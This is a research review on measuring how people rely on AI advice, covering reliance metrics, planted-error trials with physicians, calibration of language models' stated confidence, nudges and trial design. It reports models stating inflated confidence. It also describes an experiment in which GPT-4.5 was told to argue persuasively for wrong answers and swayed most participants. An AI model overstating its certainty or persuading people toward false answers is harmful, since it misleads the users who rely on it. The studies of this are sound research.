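Guo and colleagues divide both figures by the 4 points the combination could have added, which gives 0.53 and 1.23. They add up to more than 1 because the doctor did worse than the baseline. Dividing by the possible gain makes experiments easier to compare, but it can make small losses look large when there was little to gain, so it is sensible to report the percentage points as well.

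Measuring the loss in payoffs shows whether a departure from the appropriate level matters. If a model were right in 51% of disagreements and nothing indicated which ones, the appropriate level would be to follow it in 100% of them. A person who never followed it would be as far from that level as possible but lose only 2 percentage points of accuracy in those cases. If missed illnesses do more harm than false alarms, the same steps apply with payoffs that reflect this, and the best rule may be to follow the model more readily when it predicts illness than when it predicts none.

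### Why accepted errors can mislead

Researchers more commonly define reliance by how each decision turned out, so adopting wrong advice is over-reliance and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. The doctor in the example gave up 50 of 90 right first judgements (56%) when the advice was wrong, but missed only 70 of 190 possible corrections (37%). A researcher using this definition might conclude that over-reliance was the bigger problem and recommend more scepticism.

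That recommendation could make the decisions worse. The doctor already follows the model less often than a rational person would, and 120 of the 170 switches led to the right answer. If a warning made the doctor drop 17 of those switches at random, the doctor would on average lose 12 right answers and regain 5. The doctor needs a better way to recognise when the model is likely to be wrong.

Even the rational decision-maker accepts 30 wrong answers, because the model sometimes makes mistakes when its confidence is high. Under the common definition, all 30 count as over-reliance, although following the model was the better choice each time. It is a mistake to judge these decisions by their results. Accepted errors are still worth counting, since advice that a doctor reasonably followed can harm patients, but such errors do not show that the doctor should have known better.

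Guo and colleagues reanalysed three earlier experiments. In one, people answered questions from the American law school admission test, and explanations of the AI's advice did not improve their results. The original researchers suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed its advice more often than they should have, but this lowered their results very little. Most of the loss came from following the advice on the wrong questions, which a general warning against over-reliance would not have fixed.

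In a second experiment, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this than they were that even a rational decision-maker would have gained little from considering their opinions, so the experiment was poorly suited to finding complementary performance. In the third, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who made a judgement before seeing the AI's prediction had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss than those who saw the prediction immediately.

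The benchmark behind the main figures from these reanalyses is probably too high. When every case is different, the data contain only one outcome for each combination of facts, and the method Guo and colleagues used for those figures treats that outcome as predictable from the facts. In the invented example, this hindsight would raise the benchmark from 89% to 94% and the discrimination loss from 4.9 to 10 points. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together, which avoids this mistake, and report that their conclusions held.

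The benchmark can also be too low if the records omit information the decision-maker has. A doctor who rejects the model's advice because the patient looks pale may be using better information than the analyst has. The framework also does not explain why a discrimination loss occurs. People may misjudge the model, themselves, or both.

### Three views of appropriate reliance

Researchers have not agreed on a standard way to measure appropriate reliance. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 peer-reviewed experiments that measured it and found three views of it. Ten studies used what they call the traditional view, which is based only on the advice and the final decision. Ten others used the appropriateness view, which is based on comparing the first judgement with the final decision and leads to the two relative measures. The other two used the dominance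 view, which is based on whether the technology's influence was beneficial or harmful. The table applies all three views to the invented example.

| First judgement → advice → final decision | Cases | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right → right → right | 660 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |
| Wrong → right → right | 120 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
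| Wrong → right → wrong | 70 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Right → wrong → right | 40 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right → wrong → wrong | 50 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Wrong → wrong → wrong | 60 | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |

Under the traditional view, 110 cases count as over-reliance, although in 60 of them the doctor was already wrong before seeing any advice. Under the dominance view, a successful correction is "beneficial over-reliance", which is confusing because most people use "over-reliance" to mean a mistake.

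Even studies that use the same term may divide by different totals. Raees and Papangelis list formulas that divide both kinds of error by all initial disagreements, which gives the doctor an over-reliance of 18% (50 of 280) and an under-reliance of 25% (70 of 280). Over-reliance now looks like the smaller problem, but it looked larger when each error was divided by the number of opportunities to make it. Studies should therefore publish the number of cases for every combination of first judgement, advice and final decision, so that readers can calculate the measure they prefer.

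The review also found that little of this research involved professionals doing their own work. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, mostly people recruited online, for tasks such as identifying birds or solving mazes. About seven used simulated advice rather than a working AI system. Twenty used a protocol with several steps, so asking for a first judgement could have affected results in much of the literature. Thirteen reported over-reliance and eight under-reliance, which may make it seem that people mainly need to be more cautious.

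### Two models with the same number of errors

How much people rely on a model can depend on the pattern of its mistakes as well as the number. Von Felten and colleagues asked 46 British adults without medical expertise to diagnose fictitious patients as having a cold, influenza or dengue fever, first alone and then with advice from a statistical model. Each person saw 60 cases with each of two models. One had been trained on equal numbers of cases of all three diseases. The other had been trained mostly on dengue cases, an example of *class imbalance*, so it suggested dengue far too often. The researchers chose the cases so that each model was right 30 times and wrong 30 times.

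| | Balanced model | Unbalanced model |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 55% | 12% |
| Relative self-reliance | 58% | 75% |

People seem to have noticed that the unbalanced model kept suggesting dengue, and largely stopped following it. Their higher relative self-reliance does not show better judgement, because they followed the model's bad advice more readily than its good advice. On average, they gave up 25% of their right answers when the model was wrong, and corrected only 12% of their wrong answers when it was right.

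The researchers also studied *base-rate neglect*, the tendency to give too little weight to how common something is. They had told participants that colds were extremely common and dengue very rare in Europe. Compared with the balanced model's advice, the unbalanced model's advice doubled the odds that people chose dengue rather than a cold. In an exploratory analysis, people working with the unbalanced model also chose dengue more often as the experiment went on in their first judgements, which they made before seeing the advice for that case. If this trend is real, a first judgement late in a long experiment no longer shows what the person would have thought without the model.

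The design makes it hard to say how people should have responded. The cases came from a data set in which the three diseases were about equally common, so participants who took seriously the statement that dengue is rare would have been marked wrong more often. In testing, the balanced model was right about 82% of the time and the unbalanced one about 73%, but participants saw each fail in half the cases. Von Felten and colleagues used this higher error rate to get enough errors of both kinds to calculate the measures, and other researchers add errors to advice for the same reason.

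### Tests with planted errors

If a model is wrong in 2% of cases, a doctor who reviews six cases will probably not see an error. In a planted-error test, researchers therefore put mistakes into the advice and observe whether people adopt them. Because the researchers choose the mistakes, they can also give some people correct advice and others wrong advice on the same case.

Qazi and colleagues used this method in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and ordinary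 medical resources. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the recommendations in three of the six cases contained deliberate errors. Graders scored the answers with a rubric, without knowing which group each physician was in.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
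| Most likely diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages understate the effect of an error, because half the cases in the second group had no planted error. If the errors did not affect scores on those cases, the 14-point difference amounts to about 28 points per flawed case. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the errors affected only those participants, they lost about 40 points per flawed case.

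The trial is small, and its registered protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 enrolled participants, six more than the results cover. But the difference is large enough to show that bad advice can still mislead physicians who have taken a 20-hour course. The trial does not show whether the course helped, since all the physicians had taken it.

It is less clear how much of the difference is due to automation bias. In three cases, physicians in the error-free group had useful advice that the others lacked, so they would have done better even if everyone in the other group had recognised and ignored the errors. The Pakistani trial had no group without advice, so it cannot show how far the errors pushed physicians below their unaided performance. The experiment with two index funds did have such a group. Compared with no advice, a chatbot's good advice raised the share of correct choices by 23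 percentage points, and its bad advice lowered it by 30.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations reduced accuracy significantly below the baseline.

Experience may offer some protection against following wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The suggestions were single categories rather than explanations in fluent language. The review calls it plausible that fluent text makes automation bias more likely, but reports finding no study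 that tested this directly.

### Whether people behave the same way when errors are rare

In the Pakistani trial, half the cases in one group contained planted errors. In the mammogram study, 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong, after ten correct ones meant to establish the system's credibility. A tool that failed this often would probably not stay in use for long, so it matters whether people would respond the same way to a more accurate one.

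Whether a doctor should follow a model's advice depends on how often the model is right. Suppose a doctor is right in 80% of yes-or-no cases, and the doctor's errors are independent of the model's. If the model is right half the time, the doctor is right in 80% of their disagreements and should usually ignore the model. If the model is right 98% of the time, it is right in 92% of their disagreements and the doctor should usually follow it. A doctor who learned to resist the model in the first situation would make many needless mistakes in the second. A high score for rejecting planted errors therefore does not prove good judgement in practice.

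People may accept wrong advice more or less readily at work than in a test. Those who notice several errors during a test may become wary, in which case the test understates how readily they would accept a rare one. *Adjust for Trust* suggests that being misled into a wrong decision is likely to reduce trust, although its participants learned the right answer after every case and many professionals do not. People who have seen hundreds of good recommendations may also stop checking. On the other hand, doctors in an experiment know that no patient will suffer, so they may check less carefully than they would at work.

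Planted errors may also differ from a model's own errors in how easy they are to catch and how much damage they do. Real errors often occur in hard cases, where the doctor is likely to make the same mistake unaided, as many did in the study by Cusacovich and colleagues. An error planted in an easy case may be easier to catch, but it can do more damage than the average real error because it can mislead a doctor who would otherwise have been right.

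A planted-error test can show that people are vulnerable to a certain kind of mistake, but estimating how much harm a tool will do also requires the tool's real error rate. If each error causes a loss of 28 points and errors occur in 2% of cases, the average loss is about 0.6 points, which the benefits of good advice could easily outweigh. If people check less when errors are rare, the loss per error will be higher than 28 points, and this calculation will underestimate the harm.

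Researchers could measure this directly by randomising the error rate. Three groups of doctors might each work through a long series of cases, with errors in 2%, 10% or 50% of the recommendations depending on the group. Near the end, everyone would see the same planted error. If the 2% group caught it less often than the 50% group, short tests with many errors would understate the danger. Such a study would be expensive because a low error rate requires many cases. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, the 22 physicians who received flawed advice faced 66 errors in 132 case assessments. At an error rate of 2%, the same number of errors would require 3,300 assessments.

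### When the advice is a conversation

These measures are easiest to apply when the person makes a judgement first, the model gives one answer, and the person either adopts it or does not. A conversation with a language model may meet none of these conditions. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have mostly studied reliance in classification tasks with a fixed right answer, and that generative AI may need different measures.

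When the advice is a number, researchers can measure partial agreement with the *weight of advice*, which is how far the person moved from their first estimate divided by how far the advice was from it. If a lawyer values a claim at $100,000, the model says $160,000 and the lawyer revises the estimate to $130,000, the weight is 30,000/60,000, or 0.5. (Raees and Papangelis print the ratio upside down, which would give 2.) A weight of 0.5 is neither good nor bad in itself. If the claim is worth $130,000, the lawyer's revised estimate is better than both the first estimate and the model's. Guo and colleagues' framework does not allow for this, because its decision-maker must choose one answer or the other.

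To measure whether people follow good advice on a treatment plan or a legal strategy, researchers have to break it into parts. Suppose a model makes five suggestions about a patient, and three would improve the doctor's plan while two would make it worse. A doctor who adopts two of the good suggestions and one of the bad ones has followed 67% of the good advice and 50% of the bad. In the Nigerian study, these two shares were almost equal. The shares count every suggestion equally, so a doctor could adopt two trivial improvements and one dangerous drug and still seem to be choosing well. Researchers therefore also need blind ratings of the whole plan before and after the advice.

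People often follow just part of the advice they get. Clinical officers in Kenya only partly followed more than half of the red alerts that experts reviewed. A coding scheme with two categories, "followed" and "ignored", would misclassify all those cases, and the estimated reliance would depend mainly on which category the coders preferred.

In a conversation, the person can also influence the advice, as Everett and colleagues found when their model saw the doctor's answers. A researcher who compares only the final decision with the model's last message might mistake the doctor's influence on the model for reliance on its advice. Recording the doctor's initial view outside the chat doesn't prevent this influence, but it shows what the doctor thought at the start. Having the model assess the case separately shows its initial answer too.

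Some professionals ask the model before they have formed a view, so there is no first judgement to compare with their final decision. A researcher can instead randomise the content of the advice, as in the Korean pension experiment, and measure how far final decisions follow it. The researcher still needs a reference standard or a blind rating to find out whether the advice improved those decisions.

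Reliance is hardest to detect when the model leaves something out. If a lawyer asks for precedents and the model omits the one that defeats the claim, the lawyer may stop searching. Both relative measures miss this case because there is no wrong advice to reject and no disagreement to count. To detect it, researchers need to compare how often lawyers using the model find the missing precedent with how often a separate group finds it without the model.

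## Confidence, and ways to correct over- and under-reliance

A model's mistakes do less harm if people can tell which of its answers are likely to be wrong. The most obvious clue is the model's own confidence, which a language model will state as a percentage for almost any answer if asked. The percentage is useful only if it matches how often answers given that percentage are right and the reader takes it into account.

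### Calibration and how to calculate it

A model is well *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. For example, if a well-calibrated model answers 100 yes-or-no questions with 90% confidence and another 100 with 60% confidence, about 90 answers in the first group and 60 in the second should be correct.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Calibration error | Brier score |
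|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 75 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 0 | 0.24 |
| All answers | 200 | 135 | 0.075 | 0.225 |

The *expected calibration error* is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence, and weight each group by its size:

expected calibration error = sum over groups of (answers in the group / all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

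In the example this is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.075. The Brier score averages the squared errors, as it did for loan forecasts. At 90% confidence, each right answer scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one 0.9² = 0.81, so 75 right and 25 wrong answers average 0.21. At 60% confidence, the scores are 0.16 and 0.36, so 60 right and 40 wrong answers average 0.24. The Brier score for all 200 answers is 0.225.

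Well-calibrated confidence does not always help people choose which answers to check. If the model gave all 200 answers with 67.5% confidence, its calibration error would be zero and its Brier score would improve slightly, to 0.219, but every answer would look equally reliable. Researchers therefore also measure *discrimination*, often with the *area under the curve* (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 if confidence is uninformative and 1 if every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. The model in the table has an AUC of 0.59.

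The harm from a calibration error depends on how accurate the reader is. The model's "90%" answers are right 75% of the time, so a person who is right 70% of the time should follow them despite the exaggeration. A person who is right 80% of the time should not, but would if they believed the 90%. If this person's errors are independent of the model's, the two will disagree on 35 of 100 such questions. The person will be right on 20 of these and the model on 15, so always deferring to the model gives five fewer right answers.

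The exaggeration therefore misleads people whose own accuracy is between 75% and 90%. It can also mislead someone who acts on the answer without an opinion of their own. For example, a surgeon who operates only when a diagnosis is at least 80% certain would operate after reading "90%", although the true figure is 75%.

### The model's probability, its words and the reader's impression

A language model generates text by assigning a probability to each possible next piece of text. If it has to answer A, B, C or D, researchers can compare the probabilities of the four letters. This *internal probability* is usually hidden from users, and *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that even researchers often cannot get it for commercial models. *Stated confidence* is what the model writes about its own certainty, such as "90%" or "almost certainly". The model generates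 these words like any others, so they need not match its internal probability. The reader then judges how likely the answer is to be right, and the answer's style may affect that judgement as much as its content.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared the probabilities that language models assign internally to their answers with people's confidence in those answers. The 301 participants, all living in the United States, read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated the probability that each answer was right. When people read the models' ordinary explanations, their estimates had a much larger calibration error than the models' internal probabilities. On multiple-choice questions, people mostly overestimated the models' accuracy.

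People were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal probabilities. The models' explanations evidently did not convey much of the available information about which answers were doubtful.

Longer explanations made people more confident, with no sign that they helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the model's responses, from just the answer and the model's level of confidence to a full explanation. People's confidence rose with length, but the AUC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest responses.

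The choice of questions probably made people look more gullible than they are. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low internal confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. Someone who knew how well these models did on ordinary questions would have overestimated them here. The choice of questions does not explain why people were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, because a mixture of doubtful and near-certain answers should make that easier.

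### How well current models state their confidence

Most recent studies measure stated confidence, because it is available for every model. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of 11 models from 2024 and 2025, found an average confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. The models were overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. In one test, they guessed a person's age at death from sex and current age, then stated the chance that the guess was close. When the guess had to be within one year, the average stated chance was 34.2%, while the chance according to American life tables was 9.6%.

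A model could be well calibrated across all of a hospital's cases and still be badly overconfident on the difficult ones that doctors bring to it. This matters for professionals who consult a model mainly when they are stuck.

Newer models vary widely in how well their confidence matches their accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers with at least 90% confidence. In one condition, its 123 answers in that range had an average confidence of 98.5%, but only 83% were right. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the same condition. On 200 difficult multiple-choice questions, ffrench-Constant and colleagues found Brier scores, where lower is better, from 0.103 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Picking one of the four options at random and always stating 25% confidence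 would score 0.1875, better than five of the 15 models. These scores do not measure calibration alone, because more accurate models also tend to get better Brier scores.

Having a model reason for longer does not reliably solve the problem. Within the GPT-5 family, ffrench-Constant and colleagues found better scores at standard and high reasoning effort than at low effort. But *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6's calibration error on logic problems rose from 0.341 before it worked on them to 0.472 afterwards. Long reasoning may make a model too confident, just as long explanations make readers too confident.

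Performance on one task is also a poor guide to performance on another. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), models guessed authors' ages, and the stated confidence of five out of six was either unrelated to whether they were right or higher when they were wrong. Similar problems occur in medicine, though the tasks are very different. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) found that the stated confidence of two small models did not separate right from wrong answers to questions about medical images that required several steps of clinical reasoning.

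A model's confidence also depends on how the user asks for it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models were better calibrated when an answer appeared to come from the user rather than from the model. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that a confidence threshold set with one prompt may not work with another. A hospital that wants doctors to double-check every answer below 80% confidence should therefore test that rule on its own cases, with the prompt its doctors will use.

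One can also ask the model the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (Barone, Selvaggi and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation in which some measures of consistency worked better than the model's stated confidence, but cautions that repeated answers can share the same mistake.

### Whether people learn how reliable a model is

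People might learn from experience how far to trust a model, whatever confidence it states. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability. They then discussed five of them with an adviser and answered those five again.

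In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, instructed to argue as persuasively as possible for an answer the researchers had chosen. In the first four conversations, that answer was always right, right half the time, or always wrong, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant's first answer. The table shows how many participants then switched to the adviser's answer.

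| | Adviser right in all four earlier conversations | Right in two | Right in none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, with feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2, without feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3, with feedback | 67% | – | 21% |
| Experiment 3, without feedback | 38% | – | 48% |

Participants who received feedback, meaning they were told the right answer after each conversation, relied less on an adviser that had always been wrong. Those who received none made no detectable adjustment, since the difference between 38% and 48% could be chance. Fewer people switched in the third experiment because its last question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, whereas the last question in the first two experiments was one they were unsure about.

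Some participants noticed the errors but did not act on them. In the second experiment, people rated the always-wrong adviser as incorrect more often than the always-right one, but followed both equally.

Feedback is also limited because it shows how often an adviser is right, but not when it is about to be wrong. In the third experiment, the adviser's last answer was wrong for everyone. After four good recommendations confirmed by feedback, this wrong answer led 67% of people to abandon a right answer, although their average confidence in such right answers had been 95%. Their trust was reasonable, given the adviser's perfect record.

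A good record also had a larger effect on persuasion when the adviser was a model. In the fourth experiment, where everyone received feedback, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people after four right answers and 55% after two right and two wrong. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

These participants were mostly psychology students. Professionals know more about their work than the participants knew about the puzzles, so they may notice more errors without feedback. An ordinary assistant is also not instructed to defend a false answer. But a model that is wrong once in 50 cases gives users far fewer chances to learn than one that is wrong four times in a row.

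### Remedies and how researchers tested them

Steyvers and colleagues instructed the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". People's confidence in the models' answers rose and fell with the wording. The researchers then simulated an assistant that expressed its uncertainty accurately by keeping only the responses in which the wording matched the model's internal probability. People's estimates of whether the model was right became better calibrated and distinguished right answers from wrong ones more reliably, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve.

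The likely reason is that participants knew too little to find a better answer when they doubted the model's. Across the multiple-choice experiments, when participants rejected the model's answer, their own answer was right 33% of the time and the model's was right 39% of the time. A warning that an answer is doubtful is more useful to a doctor who can order a test or consult a colleague, but the experiment did not examine this.

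Telling a model to sound unsure can also introduce errors. In one question, two carts collide and stick together, and GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they then have the same velocity. When told to sound unsure, it wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. Training may work better than instructions. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports a training method that led a model to express low confidence in most of its errors without making its reasoning less accurate.

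Sources give the reader something to check, but their effect is hard to isolate in the existing trials. All the judges who received JudgeGPT got footnotes, and the law students' two tools differed in much more than whether they looked up sources. Researchers could test the effect directly by showing the same answers with and without links, planting some claims that the linked document does not support, and recording who opens the link and who notices the unsupported claims. A link to a genuine medication list does not help if the list is out of date. Barone and colleagues recommend that a model's account of a patient also preserve where and when each fact was recorded.

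Explaining a model's prediction might expose a mistake or make it more convincing. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes a study in which clinicians received predictions from an imaging model with a systematic bias. Their accuracy was 61.7% without explanations and 63.9% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. In the house-price experiment by Guo and colleagues, the new kind of explanation helped with one model but not the other.

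Asking for a first judgement made the veterinary radiologists agree less with the model, whether it was right or wrong. It also does not always prevent persuasion, since everyone in the experiments by Jones and colleagues had already given an answer. Many studies cannot test whether a first judgement helps because they ask every participant for one. In *ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2023), 50 physicians answered questions about a filmed patient with chest pain, then reconsidered their answers after reading GPT-4's advice.

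Jones and colleagues gave all participants a general warning that the adviser might be wrong and that they should think critically. Most people in the first two experiments still switched to its answer. Because every participant was warned, the experiments cannot show whether the warning had any effect.

### A trial of warnings about particular answers

A warning can also vary with the quality of each recommendation. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians. A *behavioural nudge* changes how a choice is presented but leaves people free to choose. According to FindATrial's *Behavioral nudges to reduce doctors' overreliance on AI diagnostic suggestions*, physicians needed at least 10 hours of structured training in language models to take part.

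Each physician evaluated six written cases and could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1 for each. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. This rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families. Reviewers scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning with a rubric, without knowing which group each physician was in.

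Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9, p = 0.016). That is about half of the 14 points by which planted errors had lowered physicians' scores in the earlier Pakistani trial, though the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT. The result is good evidence that the nudge helped under these conditions, but the interval includes very small benefits.

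The trial tested both parts of the nudge together, so its results don't show which one worked. Half the advice in the trial was deliberately wrong, so the benchmark figure did not describe it, and the traffic light is more likely to have helped. If so, a second opinion from three other models helped the physicians. Adding a group that saw only the benchmark figure would settle this.

The planted errors may also have been unusually easy for the three models to detect. The researchers put these errors into ChatGPT's recommendations, so there is no reason to expect other models to make the same mistakes. But models can share real errors, for example if they learned from the same outdated guideline, and then the light would stay green. Before adopting such a system, a hospital should check how often the light turns red for errors that the model makes on its own.

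Syfrah reproduces the registered question, which was whether the nudge reduces uncritical acceptance of incorrect recommendations. The overall score can't be used to answer it, because it combines cases where the advice was right with cases where it was wrong. In a trial where half the advice is wrong, the invented effects below would all produce the same 7.6 points.

| Effect when advice is wrong | Effect when advice is right | Average in the trial | Average if 5% of advice is wrong |
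|---|---|---|---|
| +15.2 | 0 | +7.6 | +0.8 |
| +7.6 | +7.6 | +7.6 | +7.6 |
| +25.2 | −10.0 | +7.6 | −8.2 |

In the second row, green lights help physicians accept good advice they would otherwise have rejected, as many of the kidney specialists did. In the third row, the nudge makes physicians suspicious of all the advice, so it would improve decisions only if more than about 28% of the advice were wrong.

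### Separate results for right and wrong advice

A remedy for over-reliance should prevent more errors than it causes by leading people to reject good advice. Suppose a warning makes doctors 20 percentage points less likely to follow the model whenever they disagree with it. If the model is wrong in half of the disagreements, as it might be in a test with planted errors, the gains and losses cancel out. If the model is right in 80 of every 100 disagreements, the doctors avoid 4 errors but lose 16 right answers. A study that measured only how often doctors accepted wrong advice would show a benefit in both cases.

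This warning raises relative self-reliance by 20 points and lowers relative AI reliance by the same amount, so the doctors have not become better at recognising bad advice. Researchers should therefore report how often people follow right and wrong advice, with and without the remedy. A hospital can then weight the results by the model's real error rate and by how serious each kind of error is.

Evaluations should also report the time a remedy takes, separately for right and wrong advice. People spend most of that time on right advice, because most of the advice they check is right. Suppose a doctor needs two minutes to check a recommendation, 2% of recommendations are wrong, and checking catches half of the errors. Checking every recommendation takes 200 minutes per error caught. If the 20% of recommendations with the lowest confidence contain 60% of the errors, checking only those takes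 about 67 minutes per error caught, but leaves the other 40% of errors unchecked. If confidence is unrelated to accuracy, checking only the lowest-confidence recommendations still takes 200 minutes per error caught.

Barone and colleagues point out that the two extra minutes per case in the GPT-4 management trial could reflect either useful thought or the burden of checking the output. Researchers can test whether the time was well spent by giving every participant a fixed total time for a long series of cases. Time spent on one case is then unavailable for the others, so a remedy that takes too long will lower the quality of the remaining decisions.

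## Randomisation, missing outcomes and sample size

A hospital that wants to know whether a language model reduces the number of patients harmed by wrong decisions can randomly assign doctors' access to the model's advice by patient, by doctor or by ward, and each design measures a slightly different effect.

### Randomising cases, professionals or sites

| What chance assigns | What the comparison shows | How the control group can change too |
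|---|---|---|
| Cases | The effect of seeing advice on one case, for a professional who sees it on others | The professional applies lessons from the model to unassisted cases |
| Professionals | The effect of giving someone the tool, including what they learn from it | Colleagues pass on advice, prompts or templates |
| Sites | The effect of introducing the tool throughout a clinic, court or branch | Staff move between sites |

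A trial that randomises cases needs the fewest participants, because each doctor works both with and without the model, so differences in skill largely cancel out. But if the model's advice prompts a doctor to check one patient's kidneys before prescribing a drug, the doctor may then do so for every later patient, including those in the control group. The control cases then improve, and the trial underestimates the model's benefit. If doctors instead get used to the advice and do worse without it, the trial overestimates the benefit.

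Randomising professionals includes this learning in the effect, since each person stays in one condition, but people in different conditions can still talk to each other. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an employee who shares AI-generated templates with colleagues in the control group. It recommends choosing the unit of randomisation to match how people influence each other, so if teams share their work, researchers should randomise teams.

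Some effects appear only when a whole site adopts a model. If doctors with a model take longer over each patient, the patients of doctors without it wait longer too, so a trial within one clinic would find little difference in waiting times. Randomising whole sites can capture these effects, but there are seldom many sites to randomise. With eight clinics per arm, one unusual clinic can noticeably shift the result. An organisation that cannot introduce a tool everywhere at once can randomise the order in which sites receive it and use the sites still waiting as controls.

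Professionals can also undermine a trial by choosing which cases enter it. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, encountered this problem with software developers. In its first study, tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. In August 2025 it began a second study, in which 57 developers submitted tasks and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Between 30% and 50% of them said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Other developers declined to take part, and one participant never finished a task assigned to be done without AI.

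In the second study, returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new ones 4% less, but both intervals included no effect. METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved, because developers held back the tasks where they expected AI to help most. Randomising developers instead of tasks would prevent this, but even more developers might refuse to join. A hospital can keep doctors from holding back cases by enrolling every eligible patient in order of arrival, but it may still lose doctors who refuse to work without a model.

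### When the control group uses a chatbot anyway

For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people in July and August 2025. The interviewees had run or were running studies of how language models affect human performance, in subjects from biological risk to medicine. One compared these studies with drug trials to explain the problem of *contamination*, in which the control group gets the treatment. Almost anyone can open a chatbot, but patients in a drug trial's control group probably can't get the drug.

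Contamination makes a useful tool look less useful. Suppose using a model raises the share of correct decisions by 10 percentage points, and 80% of the assisted arm use it. If nobody in the control arm uses one, the arms differ by 8 points. If 30% of the control arm use one privately, the difference falls to 5 points, and the trial needs about two and a half times as many participants to detect it.

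The interviewees suggested blocking websites, lending participants restricted laptops, scheduling the two groups at different times, and monitoring what the control group does. Some studies also offer an amnesty, which lets participants admit afterwards that they broke the rules without losing their payment or facing another penalty. These admissions help estimate contamination, but removing those participants from the analysis can introduce bias. People may be most tempted to use a chatbot when they are struggling, so removing them can leave a stronger control group while similar people remain in the assisted arm.

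Whether a trial should block the control group's private use of language models depends on the question it is meant to answer. If a hospital's doctors already use ChatGPT on their phones, a trial that blocks it compares the new tool with a way of working that no longer exists there. A hospital deciding whether to buy the tool should let the control group work as usual and record what they use. A researcher who wants to know whether language models help at all needs a trial that blocks private use. Paskov and colleagues report wide variation in what control groups are allowed to use, from basic internet search to human experts.

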